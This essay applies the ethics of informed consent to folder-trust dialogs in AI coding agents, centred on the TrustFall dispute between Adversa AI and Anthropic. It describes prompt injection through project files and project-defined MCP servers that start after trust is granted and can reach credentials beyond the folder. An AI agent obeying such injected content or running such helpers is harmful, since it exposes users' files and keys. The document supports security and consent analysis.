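# AI agent features that require a broad grant of trust, and whether granting it is informed consent

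## Features withheld until the user grants trust, and the conditions of informed consent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands, opens web pages and calls other programs, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. The agent needs permission for all of this, and many products ask for it in a single step before the agent does any work, offering little or nothing to a user who declines. Coding tools require the user to trust a project folder. Some assistants require a connection to an entire mail account or disk, and some browser agents can act on every site where the user is logged in.

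Asking users to grant trust before they can use a feature often has a safety purpose, and most people who click to grant it want the feature. It is less clear whether the click amounts to informed consent, which means authorisation by someone who had the relevant facts, understood them and could reasonably refuse. The idea comes from medicine, where it limits what a doctor may do to a competent adult. It fits software imperfectly, but asking whether its conditions were met is more useful than asking only whether the user clicked.

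Suppose a programmer has downloaded a project from a public site and wants an agent to give a few dozen badly named variables clearer names. She opens the folder in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, which puts unfamiliar folders in restricted mode. She can still read and edit the code by hand, but no agent will run until she trusts the folder. According to the manual page *Workspace Trust*, the same decision also governs the terminal, debugging, extensions, the project's own settings and its "tasks", which are scripts supplied with the project. She therefore has to trust a stranger's scripts and settings, even though renaming variables only requires reading and editing the files in one folder.

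Pressing the button is a *trust grant*, an act (usually one click) by which a user gives software standing permission to do a class of things. The agent is a *capability unlock*, a feature that stays off until the user makes such a grant. This is a *bundled grant* because a single yes or no covers several powers that the editor could have asked about separately. The powers it confers beyond those the renaming needs are *surplus authority*. The surplus depends on the task as well as the product. A programmer who wants the agent to build and debug the whole project may need nearly everything in the bundle. Based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

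Surplus authority does harm only when it is used, which can happen through *prompt injection*, where someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. Microsoft's manual gives this risk as the reason for disabling agents in untrusted folders, since any file in a project could end up in the text the model works from. Programs that a project defines can also use this surplus authority. Many agents can use an *MCP server*, a helper program that gives the agent extra tools, such as a database connection, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that a project's files can define these helpers, and that a helper runs like any other program on the machine, with access to passwords, keys and other projects. Datadog Security Labs reports that fake recruiters have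 talked developers into downloading and trusting malicious projects.

### What a single yes shows

We can infer little from the fact that users accept a bundle, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the renaming is worth 100 to the programmer. Reading the files carries an expected loss of 5, perhaps because private code reaches the model's provider, and editing them carries an expected loss of 10, because the agent may break something. The surplus power, running the project's own programs, brings her no benefit and carries an expected loss of 60. An expected loss is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, so 60 could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 60,000.

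| What the user accepts | Benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading and editing only | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| The whole bundle | 100 | 75 | 25 |

A rational, fully informed programmer who must choose between the bundle and nothing takes the bundle, because 25 is more than 0. If the tool asked about the surplus power separately, she would refuse it and keep 85. Her acceptance therefore shows that she prefers the bundle to nothing, but it isn't evidence that she wants each part.

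In general, let *B* be the benefit, *N* the expected loss from the needed powers and *S* the expected loss from the surplus. An informed user accepts whenever *B* − *N* − *S* is above zero, so in this example she will accept any surplus with an expected loss below 85. A vendor who looks only at the acceptance rate cannot tell a harmless surplus from one that cancels most of the feature's value. The acceptable surplus also grows with *B*, so as agents become more useful, people will rationally accept more unwanted authority in order to have them.

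So far the programmer knows what she is accepting. If nobody has told her about the surplus power, she sees a net gain of 85 and accepts the bundle however large *S* is. If *S* is 90, the bundle is worth −5, and she still accepts it although an informed user would refuse. Bundling and silence are separate faults that need separate remedies, because bundling makes an informed user accept an unwanted part of a worthwhile bundle, while silence can make an uninformed user accept a bundle that leaves her worse off.

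There is also a case for bundling, because the calculation ignores the time and attention that each question takes. If answering a separate question takes time and attention worth 2 to the user, splitting off a power with an expected loss of 60 gains her 58, but splitting off one with an expected loss of 1 makes her worse off. Repeated questions also cause *habituation*, the weakening of attention to a signal as it recurs, which experiments on browser warnings have measured. Thirty experts at a March 2026 workshop, described in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), came to the view that asking users about every decision leads to habituation and not to informed consent. It is therefore reasonable to expect a vendor to split off only the powers that have a large expected loss and that many users do not need.

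### Five tests

The literature on medicine usually breaks informed consent into five elements, which Faden and Beauchamp (1986) list in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. A trust grant calls for a slightly different list. Competence is seldom the difficulty when an adult uses an office computer or an editor. The consent itself, on the other hand, hides two questions that matter a great deal for software, namely what the act covered and whether the user can undo it. That leaves five tests which apply to any trust grant:

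1. Disclosure: before the click, did the vendor state which powers the grant confers and what could go wrong?
2. Understanding: did the user grasp those facts, from whatever source?
3. Voluntariness: could the user reasonably refuse, free of threats and of pressure that the vendor created?
4. Specific scope: did the user authorise these powers over these files or accounts, or only something vaguer that the vendor then read broadly?
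5. Revocation: can the user easily take the permission back, and does that stop the software?

Faden and Beauchamp would have resisted applying informed consent to software. They grant that one could stretch the concept to cover any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as for appliance repairs or hiring a human agent, but they hold that the term's history confines it to medicine and research. The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes the wider view in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003). She argues that informed consent is a familiar part of everyday dealings, and that taking clothes to the cleaners or buying a train ticket is acceptable only if everyone involved takes part willingly and knows how the others' actions will affect them. Her view is the more useful starting point for software, although it sets a lower standard than the one for surgery.

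Disclosure and understanding need separate tests because each can occur without the other. A surgeon who undergoes an operation may already understand it without being briefed, and a patient may sign a complete and accurate form without understanding it. Millum and Bromwich also argue that the two requirements have different purposes, and that the facts a person must be told therefore need not match the facts she must understand.

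The test of scope rests on O'Neill's claim that consent is a "propositional attitude". Like belief, it attaches to a description of an action and does not extend to everything that follows from that description. If A entails or causes B, a person who consents to A without seeing the connection has not consented to B. O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a Liverpool hospital where parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and later learned that the hospital had taken whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but the parents said they had never agreed to the removal of organs, and O'Neill thinks they were right as a matter of logic.

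In *TrustFall*, the security firm Adversa AI examined the 2026 version 2.1.129 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It found that the trust dialog states that the program will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", which suggests that access is limited to the folder. Once the user agrees, however, the project's MCP servers can start, and these can reach files anywhere that the user's account can. The user has agreed to a statement about a folder, and the dialog does not help her infer that the servers could also reach her cloud passwords.

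Consent can never be fully specific, O'Neill says, because an action can always be described in more detail. *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) adds that more specific consent is not always ethically better. Broad consent can also be genuine. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make every treatment decision. Bioethicists tend to disapprove of such open-ended consent, according to *Informed Consent* (Eyal, 2025) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but since 2018 US federal rules have let people who give blood in one trial agree in advance to its use in any future trial. A broad grant of trust can therefore pass the test of scope, provided the user knew it was broad.

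Revocation matters most where permission stands for months. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of letting agents act for account holders, puts revocability first in its definition of a right to delegate, because delegation that the user cannot withdraw begins to resemble handing over the account. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found few that let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, although most of the five commercial agents they examined did. Revoking permission also does not undo what has already been done under it. O'Neill notes that nobody can have an appendix put back, and likewise a user who removes a folder from the trusted list does not recover a key that a program has already copied.

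### Authorising, and satisfying the rules

Faden and Beauchamp's main contribution is to distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do a particular thing, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. In the second sense, which they call effective consent, it is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as requirements for a particular form, a signature or a waiting period.

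They illustrate the gap with nineteen-year-old twins, one of whom needs a kidney after an accident. Her sister discusses this with surgeons and friends and decides to donate. She authorises the operation as fully as anyone could, but her consent is not effective because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even when the actual patient did not.

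On this account, a person who authorises an act must also understand that they are using their own authority to give someone else the right to do it, and that they are taking on some responsibility for the result. Going along with the act is not enough. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal assents to it in a way, but does not give permission for it.

A coding tool may proceed once the dialog has appeared and the user has chosen yes, whatever the user understood by it. A security engineer who has read the manual, knows that the project's code will run with her privileges, and accepts that has authorised it. A student who believes that the question concerns only the agent's edits has authorised less than the program will do. An office worker who just wants the box to go away has assented without authorising anything. The software cannot distinguish between these users,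 so the vendor's records will count all three as having consented.

Anthropic's stated position uses consent in the second sense. Help Net Security reports that the company reviewed Adversa AI's findings and declined them. In Anthropic's view, a user who chooses to trust the folder has agreed to the project's whole configuration, and that covers any MCP servers it defines. This is a coherent rule about where a security boundary lies, and Adversa AI does not dispute the boundary. It complains that the dialog does not tell the developer enough about what lies beyond it. Both can be right, since Anthropic is describing effective consent and Adversa AI is asking about authorisation. But calling the click consent has consequences, because authorisation moves part of the responsibility for what happens next onto the person who gives it. A vendor who counts every click as consent moves that responsibility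 whether or not the user understood.

Faden and Beauchamp compare sets of consent rules rather than asking institutions to verify the state of mind of everyone who signs. Other things being equal, one set is morally better than another if it yields more genuine authorisations, blocks fewer of them on formal grounds, and lets through fewer consents that are not substantially autonomous. This standard suits software well. A vague dialog with "yes" preselected will let through many consents that are not genuine authorisations, while a compulsory one-day wait before opening any folder would stop the security engineer along with everyone else. The institution must also consider the drawbacks of its rules, but in Faden and Beauchamp's view, anyone who defends a departure from genuine authorisation bears the burden of proof.

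### How much the user must understand

If valid consent required fully understanding what an agent can do, almost nobody could give it, and some of the people who build agents probably couldn't either. Philosophers of medicine have faced the same problem and disagree about what follows from it.

O'Neill doubts that more disclosure helps. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she wrote that people have limited time and attention, and that institutions already give them more fine print than anyone can deal with. She also rejects treating silence as consent, since a person who fails to object may simply not have noticed. For her, consent has the modest purpose of giving reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. A consent procedure can provide this by giving the person a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to ask for more, and by letting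 her withdraw easily. For a trust grant, this would mean a short, true statement of the main powers, a link to the full list, and a visible way to revoke the grant. The philosopher James Wilson, in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* (2007), accepts her criticism of the usual appeals to autonomy but finds her remedy inadequate. One worry, easy to see in software, is that a second layer of detail protects only people who suspect they need it.

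Gopal Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that consent can be valid without comprehension. Many people in clinical trials have a "therapeutic misconception" in which they believe the trial is treatment meant to benefit them, when its purpose is to gain knowledge. If valid consent required comprehension, theirs would be invalid, and researchers would have to stop many otherwise ethical studies. Sreenivasan replies that the standard view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard and makes investigators wholly responsible for comprehension. He holds that researchers have a duty to disclose information and obtain voluntary consent, and should hope that participants understand.

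Bromwich (2014) explains in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that the argument covers only trials that an ethics committee has reviewed and that would be worth joining for their direct benefit to the participant alone. In those trials, the participant's interests are safe even if she misunderstands. Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which serve the study and expose the patient to risk without benefiting her.

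Those extra procedures are the medical counterpart of surplus authority. Sreenivasan's argument offers very little support for trust grants, because a folder from the internet, unlike a trial, has had no independent review. Someone defending the click might reply that the whole bundle in the worked example still had a net value of 25, so the programmer's interests were safe whether or not she understood. But the expected loss of 60 is an average over many harmless folders and a few ruinous ones, and the vendor does not know what this project contains.

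Ordinary commerce provides a better argument for leniency. Bromwich observes that she can sell someone her laptop without understanding what the buyer will do with it or whether the sale is wise, and asks why the standard should be so much higher in medicine. One could ask the same about software, but the comparison is limited. The seller of a laptop knows what she is parting with and can lose no more than that, whereas granting an agent access to a folder may expose every file and credential that the user's account can reach.

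Bromwich also takes up Tom Walker's distinction between the information a person needs in order to consent at all and the information she needs in order to decide well, which helps to set a minimum for valid consent. The programmer must know that the project's own code may run outside the folder, because otherwise she does not know what kind of act she is permitting. The names and functions of the individual helpers are information she needs only to decide well. The vendor should disclose both, but her consent would still be valid if she did not study the details of the helpers.

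In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer challenge the view that consent is valid only as an autonomous authorisation. They argue that consent can be valid if the person asking for it has dealt fairly, which includes giving the other party a proper opportunity to understand and decide. On this view, a user who ignores a clear and honest warning has consented. The model matches how people treat most contracts. It also suits software, because an outsider can inspect a dialog but not the beliefs of a million users.

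Fair dealing is still a real requirement. Eyal raises the case of a doctor who explains a risk well and then notices that the patient has misunderstood it. The doctor should make some effort to explain again, which is a problem for any account that requires only a good explanation. Similarly, a vendor whose own research shows that most users misread a dialog can no longer claim that the wording gave them a fair chance. A dialog that leaves out a major power fails on either account, because it gives the user no basis for understanding and is not fair dealing.

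### Offer, necessity or pressure

On its face, withholding a feature until the user agrees to something is ordinary trade, like a shop withholding goods until a customer pays. Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, argue that an offer of a benefit cannot coerce anyone. They hold that coercion requires both a threat to violate a person's rights and the lack of any reasonable alternative to giving in. A programmer who declines to trust a folder loses nothing she already had. Nobody owes her an agent, and she can still rename variables by hand.

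Whether it is coercive to withhold a feature until the user grants trust depends on the user's starting point. On the definition that Eyal attributes to most philosophers, a threat is coercive if refusing would leave the person much worse off than she is now or than she is entitled to be. If an update makes a feature that a customer has already paid for conditional on a broader grant of trust, she loses something she was entitled to by refusing. The same goes for an employee whose manager expects work at the speed of an agent, although there the pressure comes from the employer, not the vendor. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, suggest why such cases feel coercive even where the consent is valid. They distinguish coercion that invalidates an agreement from "coercion as subjection", which sets back a person's interest in deciding independently.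 European data protection law has its own tests of whether consent is free when a service depends on it.

A lack of good alternatives does not by itself make consent involuntary. A very sick person may have no decent option except an unpleasant drug, and doctors may still give it to her with her consent. Eyal reports a proposal by Miller and Wertheimer that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. Applied to a trust grant, this proposal makes the vendor's reasons for bundling the powers relevant.

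Some coupling is necessary because the feature could not work without the power. In these cases, a vendor who says "trust the folder or do without" is stating a technical fact. An agent that renames variables must read and write files, and if it also checks its work by running the project's tests, it must execute the project's code. Any file it reads may contain a prompt injection, so the user cannot use the agent without accepting some risk of injection.

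Coupling a feature to a power is avoidable when the feature could work without it. The best evidence is a product that has kept the two separate. Before version 2.1, according to Adversa AI, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that the project could execute code through MCP and gave three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with MCP disabled, or refuse. Anthropic then removed the middle option. Shortening the dialog would be a reasonable motive, but the earlier version shows that the agent could run without the project's MCP servers. Visual Studio Code offers similar evidence on a smaller scale, since its settings let a user open a terminal or enable a single extension in an untrusted folder.

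Some powers fall between these extremes because a vendor could separate them, but only at some expense, for example by building a sandbox that confines the project's programs to their own folder. For these powers, the label matters less than how the expense compares with the risk. A small firm that cannot yet afford a sandbox is in a different position from a large firm that has built one and leaves it turned off.

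The layout of a dialog can also exert a milder pressure. All four coding tools that Adversa AI tested preselected yes. This is not a threat, and a user can change the answer with one keystroke. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, examines the usual defences of such nudges (they are visible, they leave reasoning intact, they are easy to resist) and concludes that a nudge undermines voluntary consent exactly when one could not justify it to the person concerned. A vendor could probably justify a default of yes for a folder the user created, where the question is close to a formality. The same default is much harder to justify for a folder that just arrived from a stranger. Bromwich's comparison of mistaken refusals with mistaken consents supports this distinction, because a person who refuses out of ignorance misses a benefit, while one who agrees out of ignorance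 lets others do what would otherwise violate her rights.

In the worked example, avoidable coupling lowers the programmer's payoff from 85 to 25. She is still better off than with no agent, so the vendor has not coerced her, but she loses 60 and gets nothing she wanted in return. How freely she accepted this loss depends on what refusing would mean for her, which the table scores as zero. She can refuse if the alternative is an afternoon of renaming variables by hand, but probably not if she has already built her working day around the agent.

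## Coding tools that keep the agent off until a folder is trusted

Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code in May 2021, well before the editor had agents. It was meant to stop a stranger's project from running programs on the computer of someone who only wanted to read it. When Microsoft added agents, it kept them off until the user trusted the folder. Other coding tools now have their own forms of *folder trust*, a grant that lets a tool load a project's settings and run its code. In May 2026, Adversa AI and Anthropic disagreed about what a user agrees to by granting this trust.

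### What restricted mode turns off

A modern code editor runs programs in the background while it displays a folder's files, even though opening the folder feels like reading. The project can influence which programs run. Chris Dias of Microsoft gave an example on the Visual Studio Code blog in July 2021. Many programmers use a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes as they type. A malicious project can include its own copy, and one small edit may be enough to make the editor run that copy instead of the one the programmer installed.

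Restricted mode closes off six routes of this kind. The Visual Studio Code manual gives a reason for each.

| Feature | In restricted mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | None run | Any file could carry a prompt injection |
| Terminal | The editor requests trust before opening one | Command shells can run scripts they find in a folder |
| Tasks | The editor requests trust before running or even listing them | The project supplies the scripts |
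| Debugging | The editor requests trust before starting | Debugging launches programs |
| Project settings | The editor ignores some of them | Some settings name a program to run |
| Extensions | Off, or limited, unless their makers have declared support | Most extensions run code, and a project's settings can misdirect some of them |

Some extensions still partly work in an untrusted folder. The built-in PHP support, for example, keeps working but doesn't use the project's setting for which program should check the code. Restricted mode disables agents entirely. The manual acknowledges that a malicious extension the user has already installed can bypass restricted mode.

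A programmer in restricted mode who tries to open a terminal, run a task or start the debugger sees a request to trust the folder. She has a particular purpose in mind at that point, which should help her judge the request, but accepting it still grants every permission that comes with trust.

Trust depends on a folder's location on the disk. The editor keeps a list of trusted folders, and every folder inside them is trusted too. The manual suggests keeping familiar projects under one trusted parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another, where the user decides case by case. A user who follows this advice will seldom be asked whether to trust a folder. But any project she later downloads into the trusted parent will have full powers without her being asked, and so will any code that contributors later add to a trusted project.

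To withdraw trust from a folder, a user opens the Workspace Trust editor and presses "Don't Trust" or deletes the folder from the list. If the folder inherited its trust from a parent folder, the button is missing and a message says that the trust comes from another folder. The user then has to find the parent in the list and remove it, which also withdraws trust from the other projects inside it unless they have their own entries.

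### Microsoft's changes to the question

Before 2021, Microsoft handled each danger separately. Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, had a warning about embedded scripts. ESLint, a popular linter that ran as soon as a project loaded, got the editor's first blocking dialog. Dias compares this approach to Whack-a-Mole. Each newly discovered weakness brought another prompt, so users had to answer several slightly different questions, none of which covered the whole project. These prompts were close to the separate grants supported by the renaming example, and they led to the problem that bundling is meant to avoid.

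Microsoft next designed a single trust prompt for the whole folder and made it as unobtrusive as possible. New folders opened in restricted mode, a mark on the settings gear or a small security icon showed the state, and the prompt appeared only when a feature required a trust decision. In testing, people ignored the notification, and very few granted trust through it. Participants in user studies thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to get the editor back to normal.

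Few people in that test granted trust, but most of the others had not noticed that there was anything to decide. A vendor can mistake such inaction for refusal as easily as it can mistake a click for informed consent.

Microsoft concluded that it had to ask at the start, in a dialog that blocked the window, whether the user trusted whoever wrote the files in the folder. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Update Improves Workspace Trust, Jupyter Functionality* (2021) reports that the company wanted users to decide early and to understand the effect of their decision. Dias explains that the question concerns authors because the editor cannot tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, whereas the user usually knows whether she got it from her employer, a friend or a stranger.

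Many users disliked the dialog, which appeared for every new folder. Microsoft's interviews had suggested that most developers keep their work in one main folder which they consider safe, so the company added a checkbox to the dialog for trusting the parent folder and everything in it. Users who chose this option were not asked again about anything stored there.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the parent folder holds. In the earlier example, the programmer lost 2 by answering a question and an expected 60 by letting an unknown project run its own programs. If her familiar projects carry no appreciable risk, trusting the parent saves her 2 on every project but adds an expected loss of 60 on each one she would otherwise have left restricted. She gains overall only if she would have restricted fewer than one project in thirty. A folder of her employer's code probably meets this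 condition, but a folder of downloads almost certainly doesn't.

In June 2026 Microsoft reversed both decisions, at least in part. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) made restricted mode the default for new folders, with a banner across the top instead of a dialog. According to the release notes, the dialog had interrupted people before they could look at the folder's contents. The same release removed the "Trust Parent" button from the Workspace Trust editor because it looked just like the "Trust" button beside it, and people could easily trust more folders than they meant to. Users can still trust a parent folder by typing its path into the list.

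The current default resembles the quiet design that failed in testing, though a banner that stays until the user dismisses it is harder to miss than a mark on a gear icon. By 2021, Dias had already turned off the dialog on his own machine and kept the banner as a reminder, and he thought colleagues who also hid the banner had gone too far. But Dias knew what restricted mode was, and the release notes cite no new user studies, so it is unclear whether newcomers will now understand why their agent does not run or will again assume the editor is broken.

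### Gemini CLI, Zed and CoCo Desktop

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a much more informative trust dialog than Visual Studio Code. But as of August 2026, Google's *Trusted Folders* described the feature as disabled by default, and users have to edit a settings file to turn it on.

Once the user has done so, Gemini CLI scans each new folder before asking the user to trust it. The dialog lists the project's custom commands, MCP servers, "hooks" (scripts that can intercept what the agent does), skills, and any settings that would override the user's own. It separately flags dangerous settings, such as one that approves certain tools automatically or turns off the sandbox. The user can then trust the folder, trust its parent, or decline.

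If the user declines to trust the folder, the agent still runs, in what Google calls safe mode. It ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to any MCP servers, and asks for the user's approval before every use of a tool, even if she has turned on automatic approval elsewhere. It also won't load any custom commands, even the user's own, which she presumably trusts. Still, safe mode shows that an agent can be of some use in an untrusted folder.

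Zed, another code editor, had no trust step until late 2025. In *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, Swanson (2025) credits the change to Aaron Portnoy of the security firm Mindgard, who reported that merely opening a project could start programs specified by the project. Zed now opens new projects in a restricted mode, in which it does not apply the project's settings or start the MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor) defined in them. Users who work only with their own code, or inside a disposable virtual machine, can set Zed to trust every project.

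CoCo Desktop, from the data company Snowflake, is stricter. Snowflake says that until the user trusts the workspace, a trust gate replaces the chat box and the agent can't access files.

These products all use the word "trust", but they differ in what a user loses by declining. CoCo Desktop and Visual Studio Code disable the agent entirely. Gemini CLI, with folder trust enabled, still offers a slower version of the agent that runs without the project's additions and must ask before acting. Visual Studio Code disables the agent because of prompt injection, which is also a risk in Gemini CLI's safe mode. A hostile file can still reach the model there, and the protection depends on the user reading each request before approving it.

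### The TrustFall dispute

Adversa AI published its TrustFall findings on 7 May 2026 after testing Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, the MCP servers that a project defined could start as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog, before the model took any action. A project's settings could also approve its own servers, so the user was not asked again.

The exposure was the same in each tool, but the dialogs were not.

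| Tool, May 2026 | Warned about MCP servers | Listed each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI has the best trust dialog of these tools, but if Google's documentation is right about the default, only people who have switched it on will see it. The dialog's list of servers is also less helpful than it looks, because the project chooses the names, and Adversa AI points out that a harmful server can have an ordinary name such as "linter" or "formatter". The list helps a user who notices that a small text-processing project includes a database connection, but it helps little when the name is plausible and the user can't tell what the program behind it does. Cursor CLI's general warning may be nearly as useful, since it tells users that MCP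 servers are involved, though only those who know what such a server can reach will see why that matters.

Anthropic declined the report because it counts accepting the dialog as consent to everything the project ships. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's rule is that code violates the security boundary only if it runs before the user accepts. Adversa AI does not dispute that boundary. Its complaint is about disclosure, because it thinks a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside, not letting programs act on the rest of her machine.

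Anthropic's rule is more than a convenience, because working on a software project nearly always means running its code sooner or later. Dias noted in 2021, writing about Visual Studio Code, that installing a project's components, building it or running its tests all execute code that its authors wrote, with the user's own privileges. A developer who intends to do any of this gains little from a separate warning about MCP servers, because a hostile project could do the same damage through its test scripts. A single boundary is also easier to explain and defend than many partial ones.

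But that defence assumes that the user has already decided to run the project. Many people open an unfamiliar folder to find out whether they want to. Help Net Security describes developers' old habit of looking at what is inside before running anything, and asking an agent to explain the code is a natural way to look. When these users accept the dialog, the project's programs start before they have inspected anything.

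Adversa AI also argues that Anthropic is inconsistent. A project's settings can ask Claude Code to stop seeking permission for the agent's own actions. In the version Adversa AI tested, this triggered a second dialog, in red, with the exit option preselected. A project that approved its own MCP servers triggered no such dialog, although those servers run whether or not the model decides to use them. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning on one is additional defence, not evidence that the other lacks a boundary. That is enough to rebut a charge of broken security, but it doesn't explain why a user needs a prominent warning in one case and no mention in the other.

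Adversa AI tested the other three tools only after Anthropic had answered. It then decided not to report the behaviour to each vendor as a flaw, because it considered the behaviour a convention, which can't be disclosed to a company the way a vulnerability can. As a result, Anthropic is the only vendor whose reasons appear in the published dispute, and Claude Code receives most of the criticism for a practice that four companies shared. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* says that users generally don't know what a folder contains, and that it is debatable whether uninformed consent legally counts as consent.

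### Earlier flaws in the Claude Code dialog

Anthropic had accepted an earlier complaint about unclear wording in Claude Code's trust dialog. At the time, the dialog asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" In a September 2025 security advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic conceded that the question did not properly convey that "Yes, proceed" would let the program execute files in the folder without further confirmation. It rewrote the warning, released the new text as a security fix in version 1.0.87, and thanked the person who had reported the problem.

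The advisory has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which reflects what an attacker could achieve and how easily, not how badly the dialog was worded. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the software did anything its designers hadn't intended after the user agreed. The defect was that the user might not have known what she was agreeing to, and Anthropic counted this as a vulnerability.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that clicking "trust" is consent to the full configuration regardless of what the dialog disclosed. Someone defending Anthropic could still argue that the 2025 wording gave no sign that code would run, while the 2026 wording mentions executing files and leaves out only which programs will run and what they can access. The 2026 wording does disclose more, but a user can't give valid consent without knowing what those programs can access.

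Two other advisories describe flaws that Anthropic's rule plainly forbids, because the software acted before the user had agreed to anything. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug, fixed in version 1.0.111, that could let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 2.1.53, in which Claude Code read a project's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog, and one of those settings could make it skip the dialog. Both flaws scored 8.8, the same as the unclear wording, which makes sense because an attacker can get the same result whether the user is misinformed or never asked.

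The bug that hid the dialog also exposes a weakness in the general design, since the contents of an untrusted folder should not affect how the user is asked to trust it. Adversa AI counts three fixes between October 2025 and March 2026 for problems caused by a project's own settings, and complains that Anthropic fixed each setting separately without reviewing whether to accept such settings from projects at all.

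### Changes since May 2026

By November 2026 Anthropic had tightened several checks around the trust dialog. According to its manual, Claude Code used to apply a settings file meant for one developer's private preferences even in folders the user had never trusted. Adversa AI had warned that a hostile project could ship such a file. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.207, approvals in that file take effect only after the user trusts the folder, except in the user's own configuration folders. Anthropic's changelog shows that the checks spread to other features in the autumn. One code-review command now checks that the folder is trusted before it accesses the project's version history, and a directory the user adds to a session can register a source of plugins only after the user accepts a trust dialog for that directory.

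The central complaint seems to stand. According to the manual, MCP servers that a project defines have their own approval prompt, separate from folder trust. That prompt may not answer TrustFall, since the settings Adversa AI criticised exist to bypass it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code ignores a project's approval of its own servers in an untrusted folder, but only "until you trust the workspace", which implies that the project's approval still counts afterwards. Anthropic's security page describes when the trust dialog appears but does not quote it, so it is unclear from that page whether the wording has changed.

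Some sessions show no trust dialog. Companies often run coding agents on build servers, which test each proposed change automatically with nobody at the screen. Anthropic states that Claude Code loads a project's servers without asking in such sessions, so by its own account no user has consented to that project's configuration. The engineer who set up the build server arguably consented in advance on users' behalf. That argument is fair if the build server handles only code that colleagues have already reviewed, but much less convincing if it also processes changes that strangers submit. When Gemini CLI has folder trust on and runs unattended in an untrusted folder, it instead stops with an error, and the engineer has to state explicitly that the workspace is trustworthy.

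Administrators can override a project's settings across a company, which would close the gap that Adversa AI describes. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he rarely sees anyone do this.

### Folder trust under the five tests

Visual Studio Code discloses its restrictions fairly well to users who look for them. A link in the banner opens a page that lists everything restricted mode has turned off, which is close to the short statement with further detail on request that O'Neill recommends. The main question is weaker because it is about trusting people and doesn't state what a yes permits. A programmer can truthfully say that she trusts a colleague without realising that her answer lets the colleague's scripts run. Code from an honest author can also be unsafe. Swanson notes that one compromised developer account can endanger everyone who relies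 on that developer's work.

Claude Code and Copilot CLI, as Adversa AI found them, fail this test because their dialogs left out a major power. Gemini CLI passes when folder trust is on. When it is off, Gemini CLI shows no dialog, so there is no disclosure and the user does nothing that could count as consent.

There is little direct evidence of what users think they have authorised when they click. None of these companies has published a study of it, and Adversa AI's account of how a reasonable user reads the dialog is an argument without survey data. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. Microsoft saw users mistake restricted mode for a fault, and later removed a button because people could easily confuse it with the one next to it. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its wording might have misled people. However, most users of these tools are programmers, who are more likely than most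 people to know that a program started from their account can do anything they can. A vague dialog may be enough for experienced developers, but it is probably not enough for the many people whom agents have also brought in and who do not write code for a living.

How freely a user can refuse to trust a folder depends on the product. In Visual Studio Code she keeps her editor but does the work by hand, while in Gemini CLI's safe mode she keeps a slower agent. Gemini CLI is therefore evidence that Visual Studio Code could offer an agent in an untrusted folder, though with many more approval requests. Microsoft seems to be moving the other way. In the June 2026 release, it deprecated Edit mode, a built-in feature for making changes with a language model, and recommended Agent mode instead because it covers the same editing and can also run tasks and tools. Someone who wants only a few variables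 renamed doesn't need to grant that extra authority.

Refusing to trust a folder also creates a problem specific to agents. The Visual Studio Code manual advises users to stay in restricted mode until they have reviewed a project for malicious content. A large project may hold thousands of files, and restricted mode switches off the agent, the tool best suited to reading them quickly. Users may also miss malicious code when reading by eye, since Dias warns that attackers can use unusual characters to hide it in plain sight. A user who cannot realistically do the review will either give up on the project or trust it without reading it.

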